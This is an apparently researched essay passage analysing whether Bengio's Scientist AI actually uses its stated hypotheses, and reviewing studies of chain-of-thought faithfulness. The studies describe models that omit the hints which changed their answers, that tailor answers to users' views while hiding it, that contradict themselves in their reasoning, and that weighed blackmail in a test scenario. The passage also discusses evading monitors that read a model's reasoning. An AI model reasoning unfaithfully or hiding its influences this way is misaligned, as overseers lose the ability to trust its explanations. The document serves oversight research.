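In another invented case, a patient takes a heart drug and is about to start an antifungal. The hospital asks for the probability that the level of the heart drug in her blood will more than double. The network's direct answer is 0.30. The Explainer then proposes the statement "the two drugs compete for the same enzyme", and the network's answer is 0.80 when that statement is marked as true.

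This could be reasoning. The enzyme breaks down both drugs, so while it is acting on the antifungal it clears the heart drug more slowly, and the heart drug's level in the blood rises. But if the training data included several hundred case reports about this pair of drugs, and most of them contained the phrase "compete for the same enzyme", the phrase might call up what the network had stored about those patients, without any step from enzymes to clearance to blood levels. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students were more likely to name "Tide" as a detergent after memorising "ocean-moon", through association rather than inference.

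The statement has run-time influence in both cases, since the estimate rises when it is present, but the cases should differ on other inputs. If the network uses the statement as a premise, the statement should also raise the estimate for two new drugs that no case report mentions. The denial "The two drugs do not compete for the same enzyme" should lower the estimate, but a network that reacts to the phrase might raise it, because the denial contains nearly all the same words.

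A hypothesis can act as a cue only if it reaches the network's input. This happens in mediated answers under the 2026 design. It could also happen in the 2025 design if developers followed that paper's suggestion to generate short explanations while the system works on a question, but not when the network answers in a single pass.

Developers could replace the drugs' names with "drug 1" and "drug 2" and supply only the facts that the hypothesis concerns, which would leave the network with little stored knowledge to use. This would probably make the estimate worse, because case reports about this pair are good evidence and a doctor would want the system to use them. The statement "most published reports describe dangerous levels in patients who took both" would be more useful to her than the hypothesis. It doesn't explain how the drugs work, but it is closer to what produced the estimate.

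### A hypothesis too vague to fix the number

Even if the network does reason from the statement about the enzyme, it can't derive 0.80 from that statement alone, because the statement omits how strongly the drugs compete and how much the enzyme matters.

At a constant dose, the level of a drug in the blood settles at a value inversely proportional to the rate at which the body clears it. Suppose the antifungal blocks 80% of the enzyme's activity. If the enzyme normally accounts for 90% of the heart drug's clearance, the remaining clearance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28 of normal, and the level rises to about 3.6 times what it was. If the enzyme accounts for only 30%, the remaining clearance is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76 of normal, and the level rises to about 1.3 times what it was. The two drugs compete for the same enzyme in both situations, but the level more than doubles only in the first.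 The network's figure of 0.80 is therefore an estimate of which situation this patient is in, which the stated hypothesis doesn't specify.

Theories in ordinary language have this weakness in both designs. The 2026 paper deals with ambiguity by requiring the network to keep every reasonable reading open unless the data rule it out, and to express its uncertainty as probabilities. This would stop the network from confidently choosing the wrong reading. But the network also sets each reading's probability, and the reader is given no statement of why the strong interaction got 0.80 and the weak one 0.20.

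The words of a hypothesis may also come to mean something else inside the network. "Compete for the same enzyme" might mean "doctors have reported trouble with this pair", which would predict many records quite well. Bengio and colleagues consider such hidden meanings but expect them to be rare, because a wrong meaning would fit poorly with paraphrases, translations, measurements and other evidence about the claim. This argument seems strongest for claims that appear in many kinds of record, and weaker for a narrow claim about two drugs that appears in a few dozen records.

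The straightforward fix is to include the missing quantities in the hypothesis. If it specifies that the enzyme does 90% of the clearing and that the antifungal blocks 80% of the enzyme's activity, a reader can calculate the 3.6. The 2025 design allows this, since a mechanism in one of its theories may contain a complicated numerical formula. As a last resort, it even allows a theory that consists of the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor. Such a theory would completely determine the number, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to make such theories uncommon, but they may be the only ones available in a field where nobody has found a short theory that predicts well.

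### The network's part in choosing the theories

Unstated knowledge can also affect a prediction before any theory makes one, by influencing how much weight each theory gets. In the 2025 design, that weight depends on how probable the theory makes the data, and at scale the network itself has to estimate that probability.

Suppose a second theory holds that the antifungal pushes the heart drug off the proteins that carry it in the blood. The two theories are equally long, and an exact calculation shows that they explain the records equally well, so each should have a weight of 0.5. The enzyme theory gives a probability of 0.80 that the level will more than double, and the protein theory gives 0.10, so the correct average is 0.45. Now suppose the network was trained on thousands of articles that mention enzymes, and it estimates that the records are four times as probable under the enzyme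 theory. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the average becomes 0.66.

This is harder to notice than a theory that plays no part in the prediction, because the displayed weights are the ones the system used, and 0.66 follows from them. If a study refuted the enzyme theory, and the system removed it and rescaled the remaining weights, the estimate would fall to 0.10, as it should. The theories do drive the prediction here, but an unstated preference helped decide which one has the most influence. With a larger error, the protein theory might not have appeared at all.

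In the 2026 design, the network's probabilities for latent statements play the same role as these weights, so the same kind of preference could distort them.

A statistician could check the network's estimates by recomputing the fit of a few small theories without it, but this wouldn't be feasible for large theories. Developers could make the check easier by reporting each theory's prior and estimated fit separately. The 2025 paper proposes confidence intervals to reflect errors from limited computing power, which would at least show readers that 0.8 and 0.2 were rough. These intervals would be less helpful if the network's own errors distorted them.

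### Averaging over many theories and showing one

In the 2025 paper, the explanation would be a summary, while the prediction approximates an average over all theories. In the hospital case, the leading theory alone gave 0.01, while the average was 0.155.

Listing more theories doesn't always explain the prediction. Suppose a leading theory has a weight of 0.4 and 600 minor ones have a weight of 0.001 each. The leading theory puts the risk at 0.01, and the others put it at 0.25 on average, so the overall estimate is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.154. A list of the ten heaviest theories would cover 0.409 of the weight but, if its nine minor theories are typical, account for only about 0.006 of the 0.154. The 2026 version has a similar problem if the system averages over many sets of latent statements and shows the reader only one.

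This route is probably the least troubling, because explicit hypotheses do account for the estimate and the reader just can't see enough of them. The system could rank hypotheses by how much each adds to the estimate, group those that predict harm for similar reasons, and report what share of the estimate the displayed ones cover. A doctor who read "these hypotheses account for 4% of the estimated risk" would know not to rely on them.

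### What a language model can put into words

Several of these repairs require stating the missing knowledge, which may not always be possible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) investigated which internal states a model can put into words, using Anthropic models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. The researchers wanted to find the part of this internal state that the model is ready to talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the state at one layer affects the state at the last layer, from which the model picks its words. In symbols, it computes

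J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at the chosen layer)

over 1,000 prompts and over present and later positions in the text. Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the state in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the word at some point. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once in the middle layers. The part of the state that they make up, which the paper calls the J-space, never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

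This small part largely controls what the model reports. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, it answered soccer. After they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered rugby. They also split the model's representation of each concept into a portion inside the J-space and a portion outside it. Swapping the inside portion put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside portion, which holds about 93% of the variance.

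The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider without naming it. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts of this type, swaps inside the J-space redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swaps outside it did so in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed. This is moderately encouraging for readable explanations, because when an answer needs an intermediate step, the step is often something the model could report, and changing it often changes the answer.

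The model did other tasks without using the J-space. The team gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

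In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, though no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed the reported width to 65 but did not move the line breaks. "The lines are 46 characters wide" was true, but it was an idle hypothesis, since changing the representation behind it did not affect where the model broke lines.

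A Scientist AI's statements and predictions could be separate in the same way. It might correctly state that the heart drug and the other drug compete for an enzyme, but base its direct estimate on a representation that the statement doesn't affect. This may be especially likely with familiar questions. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to near zero, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions and classified the sentiment of a text about as well as before. A network that had seen thousands of similar patients might estimate a risk in the same quick way. Nobody has tested this for probability estimates, let alone in a network trained as Bengio proposes.

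Much of what lies outside the J-space appears to be grammar and bookkeeping, which a doctor wouldn't want in an explanation, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that 90% of the relevant knowledge is unstated. The lens also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. It might pick up "enzyme" but could miss "competes for the same enzyme", even if the model could output the whole phrase. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's models, though *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) provide an outside commentary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but they wrote it in discussion with one of the researchers, and the researchers were still revising their report, partly in response to the two neuroscientists' questions.

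In the language and line-width experiments, the researchers also started from a property they could name and ask about, so the experiments can't measure how much a model knows that no question would get it to state. The Explainer has a similar limit because it can only propose statements. If the network had picked up a pattern in patients' blood tests that medicine has no term for, the pattern could raise the estimate for the heart drug without appearing in any trace. An auditor might notice only that the estimate was higher than the stated hypotheses could account for. She wouldn't notice the excess if a hypothesis were as vague as "the two drugs compete for the same enzyme".

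## Does training for consistency force the network to use its hypotheses?

Bengio and colleagues argue that training would discourage hypotheses that play no part in the prediction. If the Explainer offers a rationale that doesn't support the prediction, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training will penalise the inconsistency. They make this argument in response to a problem in AI safety called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

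### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. In their main example, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have the information that the diamond is gone, because it needed a good model of events in the vault to predict the footage. But people watching the screen still see a diamond.

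The owners could train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", using cases where they know the answer. The AI could answer those cases equally well by reporting what its model of the vault implies or by working out what a person watching the footage would say. The two methods give different answers only when the footage fools people, and then nobody can supply the right answer for training.

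Bengio's approach relies on separating communication acts from factual statements, so the two kinds of answer are worded differently from the start. The Explainer must also include the truth of any claim in a question, which gives the network practice in assigning probabilities to facts as well as to reports. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on 16 April 2026, Bengio added that the original problem assumes latent quantities without names, so nobody knows where in the network to look for them. His latent statements are in ordinary language, and he expects a network that has learned the language to handle new sentences too.

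In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio treats the network as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He doesn't claim to have solved the problem, but he argues that, at worst, the network will answer "unknown" when it had the information to say more. With enough data and computing power, its confident answers should be right. A guardrail could then block any action whose safety was unknown.

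But a network can answer honestly without using the hypothesis it states. It might give accurate probabilities that a bridge's cables are corroded and that the bridge will need repairs, even if it doesn't use corrosion to predict repairs. The consistency argument is supposed to rule this out.

### How the argument runs

The argument is that training on the mediated answer adjusts the network's weights through its probabilities for the Explainer's statements, because the final average is calculated using those probabilities. On this argument, if a rationale doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities are inconsistent with one another, and training penalises the inconsistency.

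Bengio and colleagues conclude that "the expressed reasoning must actually contribute to predictive accuracy", and that training would penalize a falsely reassuring answer that looked plausible at every step but reached a harmful conclusion. In the interview, Bengio made a stronger claim about the latent statements: "that's how it constructs its internal reasoning and produces an answer".

The penalty comes from the training objective J, a number that the network is trained to reduce. J is zero only if the network gives the Bayesian posterior probability for every question in a fixed set. Bengio and colleagues specify the properties J must have but not its exact formula.

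### Two consistent networks

Suppose a city asks whether a bridge will need repairs within a year. Call this claim y, and let z be the hypothesis that road salt has corroded the bridge's cables. A network gives y a probability of 0.80 and z a probability of 0.70. Those figures fit at least two different relations between corrosion and repairs:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of repairs if the cables are corroded | 0.95 | 0.80 |
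| Probability of repairs if they are not | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80 | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.80 |

Both cases obey the laws of probability, including when we reason from repairs back to corrosion. If the bridge needs repairs, Bayes' rule puts the probability of corrosion at 0.665 / 0.80, or about 0.83, in case A and at 0.56 / 0.80, or 0.70, in case B. Both cases therefore pass any consistency check, even though the hypothesis in case B doesn't affect the prediction.

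A rationale that doesn't support its conclusion creates an inconsistency only if the network's own probabilities imply one. Suppose the network gives 0.95 and 0.45, as in case A, but its direct answer is 0.60. The mediated answer is 0.80, and training penalises the gap. The network could satisfy the consistency requirement equally well by raising its direct answer to 0.80 or by changing both 0.95 and 0.45 to 0.60, although the second change would make the hypothesis idle.

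Training data can favour one case over the other. Suppose the records cover 1,000 bridges with inspected cables. Of the 700 with corroded cables, 665 needed repairs, as did 135 of the other 300. Case A predicts these numbers, while case B predicts 560 and 240. The posterior depends on the records, so J would penalise case B heavily. Where the records bear on a hypothesis, training pushes the network towards the right relation between the hypothesis and the prediction. That helps with the justificatory standard, because a reader can then trust the network's estimate of how much more likely corrosion makes repairs.

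If nobody had inspected the cables and nothing else in the records indicated which ones were corroded, the data would show only that 800 of 1,000 bridges needed repairs, which fits both cases equally well.

Whether corrections pass back through the hypothesis also depends on which case holds. In the simplest version of a mediated answer, with q for the probability of the hypothesis and a and b for the probabilities of repairs with and without corrosion, the prediction p is:

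p = q × a + (1 − q) × b

A small change in q changes p by (a − b) times as much. The difference a − b is 0.50 in case A and zero in case B. A wrong prediction about repairs therefore leads training to adjust the estimate of corrosion in case A but not in case B. Bengio and colleagues are right that training on predictions also tests the hypotheses behind them, but it tests only the hypotheses that the predictions depend on.

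A hypothesis can be idle even when the prediction network is working correctly. If corrosion really makes no difference to repairs, case B is the correct answer and J should not penalise it. In that case, the Explainer should not have proposed corrosion. Its definition requires statements relevant to explaining the question, but gives no formula for relevance. The rule about claims can even require an irrelevant statement. For example, if the question includes an inspector's remark that the bridge is green, the Explainer must include the statement "the bridge is green".

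### The same answers from different computations

Even if training works perfectly and the network gives all of case A's figures, it may not predict repairs by first estimating corrosion. Two quite different networks could give these figures. One estimates the corrosion, then its effect on the bridge, and combines the two. The other effectively stores 0.80, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.45 as answers to four separate questions, and training has adjusted them until they agree. J depends only on the answers, so it has the same value for both networks and gives no advantage to the one that reasons through corrosion.

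Correcting the hypothesis would show which network uses it. Suppose engineers learn that the cables are probably sound and retrain each network to give corrosion a probability of 0.20. The probability of repairs should then fall to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55. The direct answer of the network that reasons through corrosion would fall to match. The other network's direct answer would stay at 0.80 until further training changed it.

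The mediated answer would fall to 0.55 in both, because it averages over the hypothesis being true and false. So Bengio's claim in the interview holds for mediated answers in case A, but it doesn't follow for direct answers, which the design also permits.

An example with only four figures makes separate storage look easier than it would be in practice, because a Scientist AI would have to answer enormous numbers of linked questions consistently. Suppose corrosion affects 1,000 observable things, such as rust stains, broken wires and road closures, and that they are related only through corrosion. A network that represents corrosion needs 2,001 figures, one for the probability of corrosion and two for each observable thing (its probability if the cables are corroded and its probability if they aren't). A network that separately stored the probability of each thing given each of the others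 would need 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 figures. A network of limited size would therefore probably come to represent something that functions like z.

This makes LawZero's argument considerably more convincing than it is for a single question. But the network might represent the bridge's distance from the sea instead of the corrosion, if distance predicts the same 1,000 things nearly as well. It could then state that salt has corroded the cables while basing its prediction on the bridge's location. It could also keep shortcuts for questions that came up often in training, since J doesn't require it to use the shared representation every time.

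### Short theories and informative explanations

The preference for short theories somewhat discourages idle hypotheses. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. When the probability of repairs is 0.80, the uncertainty is about 0.72 bits. In case A, learning the state of the cables lowers it to about 0.50 bits on average. That saves roughly 0.22 bits per bridge, or 224 bits over the 1,000 inspected bridges. If a theory needs 20 extra bits to state the link between corrosion and repairs, the 224 bits saved easily outweigh them. If corrosion made no difference, the link would save nothing, and the extra 20 bits would divide the theory's prior probability by about a million.

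The preference for short theories should keep useless clauses out of the leading theories, but not out of the explanations that readers see. A general law about salt and steel may be worth its length because it explains why cars rust, and the Explainer could still cite it when explaining a prediction about a bridge where salt doesn't matter. The preference also applies only to the length of theories, not to the network's computations, so the network might predict repairs from the bridge's age while the theory with the most weight is about salt.

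Bengio and colleagues expect the same preference to keep the meaning of each statement stable, because a hidden meaning would need extra description. When asked after his conference talk which part of the programme might be hard, Bengio named keeping meanings stable. He had arguments that meanings should not drift but could not completely rule out that they would, and he suggested tests that compare the network's meanings with an ordinary language model's.

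Developers could directly reward the Explainer for statements that reduce uncertainty about the answer. The reward for the corrosion hypothesis would be 0.22 bits in case A and zero in case B. The 2026 design doesn't specify such a reward. Bengio discussed this quantity, known as information gain, in the 80,000 Hours interview, but as a way to choose experiments that distinguish between theories.

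The reward would remove statements that clearly don't affect the predictions, but it would favour some bad ones. For example, "The city will hire a repair crew for this bridge" would reduce the uncertainty much more than corrosion does, without explaining anything. If the reward also trained the prediction network, it would encourage the network to exaggerate a hypothesis's effect. Changing the network's probabilities from 0.95 and 0.45 to 1.00 and 0.33 keeps the average at 0.80 but doubles the information gain to about 0.45 bits. Developers would therefore need to apply the reward only to the Explainer and let the data determine the network's probabilities.

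### Training chains of thought as latent variables

Researchers have already tried some of these pressures on language models. Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's proposals to chains of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer, and cite a 2024 paper that Bengio co-wrote with Edward Hu, Moksh Jain and others. That paper, *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, describes training a model to write such chains as latent variables. A training example gives the question and the correct answer but not the reasoning that connects them, so the reasoning is latent in the same sense as a hypothesis about corrosion.

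They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and the GFlowNet method that Bengio's 2025 plan favours for sampling theories. The model learned to write each chain with a frequency proportional to this score:

score = P(chain | question) × P(correct answer | question, chain)

In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence about a film expressed an opinion or stated a fact. With ten labelled examples, ordinary fine-tuning reached about 64% accuracy. Training the chains raised this to about 71%, and combining that with ordinary fine-tuning of the answers raised it to about 75%. With 50 examples the advantage disappeared, and the best version of each method reached about 90%. In another task, the model added and subtracted whole numbers using a calculator. On problems with three numbers, the trained chains gave about 95% accuracy, compared with about 72% for ordinary fine-tuning.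 On problems with five numbers, which were longer than any in training, the trained chains gave about 41% and ordinary fine-tuning about 13%.

These figures measure accuracy, not whether the answers depended on the content of the chains. The gain in arithmetic is still fairly good evidence that the answers depended on that content, because the chains carried intermediate results the model needed. The gain on film sentences is weaker evidence, because a chain that merely contained the word "opinion" could have helped as much as a sound reason. When both methods reach 90%, accuracy doesn't show whether the model used its chains.

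The score can also favor idle reasoning, because it is higher for text that the model is more likely to write. Suppose a familiar but idle chain has a probability of 0.010 and leaves the probability of the correct answer at 0.80. A less familiar chain has a probability of 0.008 and raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.95. Their scores are 0.010 × 0.80 = 0.0080 and 0.008 × 0.95 = 0.0076, so the model should write the idle chain slightly more often.

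Bengio expects structured reasoning to make a Scientist AI more accurate than current models, and perhaps more capable overall. If answers reached through the hypotheses were clearly better than direct answers, that would be evidence that the hypotheses contribute something. Wiblin was sceptical that the approach would make AI more capable, since AI companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods.

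### What remains unsolved

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve ELK, because a network may contain beliefs that no statement can express. They think part of the network could still develop an aim of its own and distort the answers that matter for safety while producing coherent explanations. They argue that such a part would have to show up in the explanations or make many coordinated errors, which training penalises.

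They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users over 100 risky messages each, the network would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the same direction. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence seems unlikely, because a single bad rule in the weights, such as treating affectionate messages as safe, could cause thousands of these errors at once.

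This reply doesn't help with idle hypotheses, even if it works against hidden aims. Case B may contain no errors, so training would have nothing to penalise.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that conditional probabilities describe only associations, and that without causal assumptions or experiments, no amount of data can identify the correct causal model. For example, bridges near the sea have more salt on their cables and also face more storms. If the storms cause the damage, the probabilities 0.95 and 0.45 could both be accurate, but protecting the cables from salt would not save any bridge.

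Bengio's plan partly addresses this. It includes training on statements about interventions, and in the interview he said the network could also learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. Such records would help if some cities had coated their cables and others had not, but they would not settle every case. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't distinguish certain causal models, such as one where an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one where the reverse is true.

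In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that most verified facts would come from mathematics, computer programs and the sciences, while on politics or psychology the network would see little except what people had said. He could imagine the training carrying over well to those subjects or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that if it failed, the network would have low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. He added that training would also require explanations to cohere with one another.

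Coherence is weakest as a safeguard on these subjects because nobody can inspect a politician's motive the way an engineer can inspect a cable. Versions of case A and case B about that motive might therefore fit the records equally well. An ideal posterior would give weight to both, but whether a trained network would is an open question.

Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also wants to fine-tune a larger existing model and see whether measures of deception improve as training continues. Neither experiment would directly measure whether the network uses its hypotheses. Comparing abilities may also be difficult. Bengio said that for most of the open models his team tried, benchmark scores fell after even a little fine-tuning on anything, probably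 because the models had been overfitted to the benchmarks.

A model could become more honest and more capable in these experiments while many of its stated hypotheses remained idle.

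## What have experiments on chain of thought found?

Researchers have tested whether ordinary language models use the reasoning they write down. Many of these models write a chain of thought before they answer, which tends to make answers to hard questions more accurate. AI companies also train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought by rewarding good answers. People can supervise these models by reading their reasoning, or having another model read it, to look for mistakes or bad intentions, but this only helps if the reasoning is related to the answer.

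To test whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answer, researchers usually either plant a hint in the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it, or damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In an invented example, a model correctly answers that Venus is the hottest planet. When someone adds "A professor thinks the answer is Mercury" to the question, the model answers Mercury and explains that Mercury is closest to the Sun. The explanation sounds reasonable, but it doesn't mention the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

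Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer systematically changed models' answers, but the cues didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is not an obvious explanation. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little, but they soon levelled off. A model that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

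Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint. The share that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

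These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also checked the cases that the search missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. The methods disagreed most about hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. The reasoning often mentioned the opinion without treating it as a reason.

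Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method but seventh by Sonnet's judgment, so comparing percentages from studies that scored the reasoning differently makes little sense. Even by the most generous method, though, the reasoning contained no acknowledgement in 17.4% of cases.

A hint in the question is easy to notice. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested hints that reach a model in other ways. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them clues to the user's views. The clue was either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. It either stated the user's view or left the model to infer it from material such as messages and browsing history. When an answer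 matched the user's view, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when it came in a message with identical wording, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the view. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between messages and tools.

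Some of these answers may have matched the user's view by coincidence, since the researchers did not show that the clue had changed each one. But coincidence would not easily explain why the same clue led to such different reasoning when it appeared in different places. The difference matters for AI agents because they get much of their information through tools.

### Contradictions without planted hints

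Planted hints are artificial, and models that leave them out of their reasoning might still mention more ordinary influences. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. If the right answer to one is yes, the right answer to the other is no. Each model answered each question ten times.

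For example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When they asked instead whether the salt flat is south of the river, it dropped this argument, reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

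The researchers flagged a pair if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors fit a general tendency to favour yes or no on questions of that type. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of flagged pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had 0.04% (two pairs).

This is the same Claude model that mentioned hints only 25% of the time in Anthropic's experiments. The two results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, probably including many where nothing biased the model towards a wrong answer.

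Arcuschin and colleagues think that the models tend to lean towards yes or no first and then write reasoning to fit, but they acknowledge that they haven't established this. Rewording a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then reach the wrong answer by actually reasoning from those facts. Two findings count against this alternative. Models sometimes gave the same film different release dates in the two versions, which kept their answer the same. The researchers could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in a model's internal activations before it had written any reasoning.

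### Damaged reasoning

A model can leave out an influence and still rely on the reasoning it did write. To find out whether it relies on the reasoning, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the text and checked the answer. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, and interfered with the reasoning in four ways:

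- They cut it off after each sentence.
- They inserted an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced all of it with rows of dots.
- They had a language model paraphrase the beginning, then let the original model continue.

One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. It asked what share of the whole population own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning but not in the question. The model continued from the false figure, calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

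It did this more on some tasks than on others. The last two columns of the table show how much the answers changed when the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted errors, averaged over the points where they made these changes. A score of zero would mean that the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
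| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the logic questions, reasoning affected the answers but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so it presumably led the model to nearly as many new mistakes as new correct answers.

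The other two changes were rows of dots, which tested whether a model benefits just from having more text to process before it answers, and paraphrasing, which tested whether it hides useful information in its choice of words. The dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing barely affected it.

When cutting the reasoning short doesn't change the answer, the answer was probably fixed before the model finished writing. Lanham and colleagues point out that the reasoning might still be accurate. A doctor who recognises measles at a glance can list the right symptoms afterwards, even though she didn't go through the list to reach her diagnosis.

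They also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, larger models also depended less on their reasoning, and every model depended on it less when the problems were easier. This is probably because a more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything down. These results worried people who hoped to supervise advanced models by reading their reasoning.

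### What an unchanged answer means

Later research has found several problems with these tests. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, describes a 2024 replication by Bentham and colleagues with three families of models. A weak model that nearly always picks option A will pick it with or without reasoning, so it will seem to ignore its reasoning when it may just be bad at the task. When Bentham and colleagues corrected for such habits, small models looked much less unfaithful. The corrected measure also closely tracked accuracy, so it may partly measure how good a model is at the task.

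Long chains of thought are also hard to test because they often repeat themselves. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deleted or altered one step at a time. Even when the step was important, the model could still recover the right answer from other steps. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model made no use of the step.

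An edit can also be too clumsy to have its normal effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares sentences that researchers wrote with sentences the model produced when it regenerated that part of its reasoning. The model had to decide whether to blackmail somebody in one scenario and whether to report wrongdoing in another. The researchers' sentences had almost no effect on its decisions, perhaps because they didn't fit the surrounding text and the model ignored or quickly corrected them. The model's own alternatives had much larger effects, in some cases stopping it from blackmailing or reporting altogether. Replacing sentences about the model's self-preservation made little difference either way, even though a reader might easily have taken them for its motive.

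Herrewijnen and colleagues add that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer, and that models sometimes answer the same prompt differently on different runs. A changed answer is therefore good evidence that the model used the edited sentence only if edits change answers more often than rerunning the same prompt does, and preferably in the direction the edit implies. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the sentence or may have found the same information elsewhere.

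### Tasks that need written steps

Lanham and colleagues found the largest effects in algebra, where the model did badly without written reasoning. According to Xin, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a model needs its chain of thought to do a task, as in this case, it struggles to evade a monitor that reads it.

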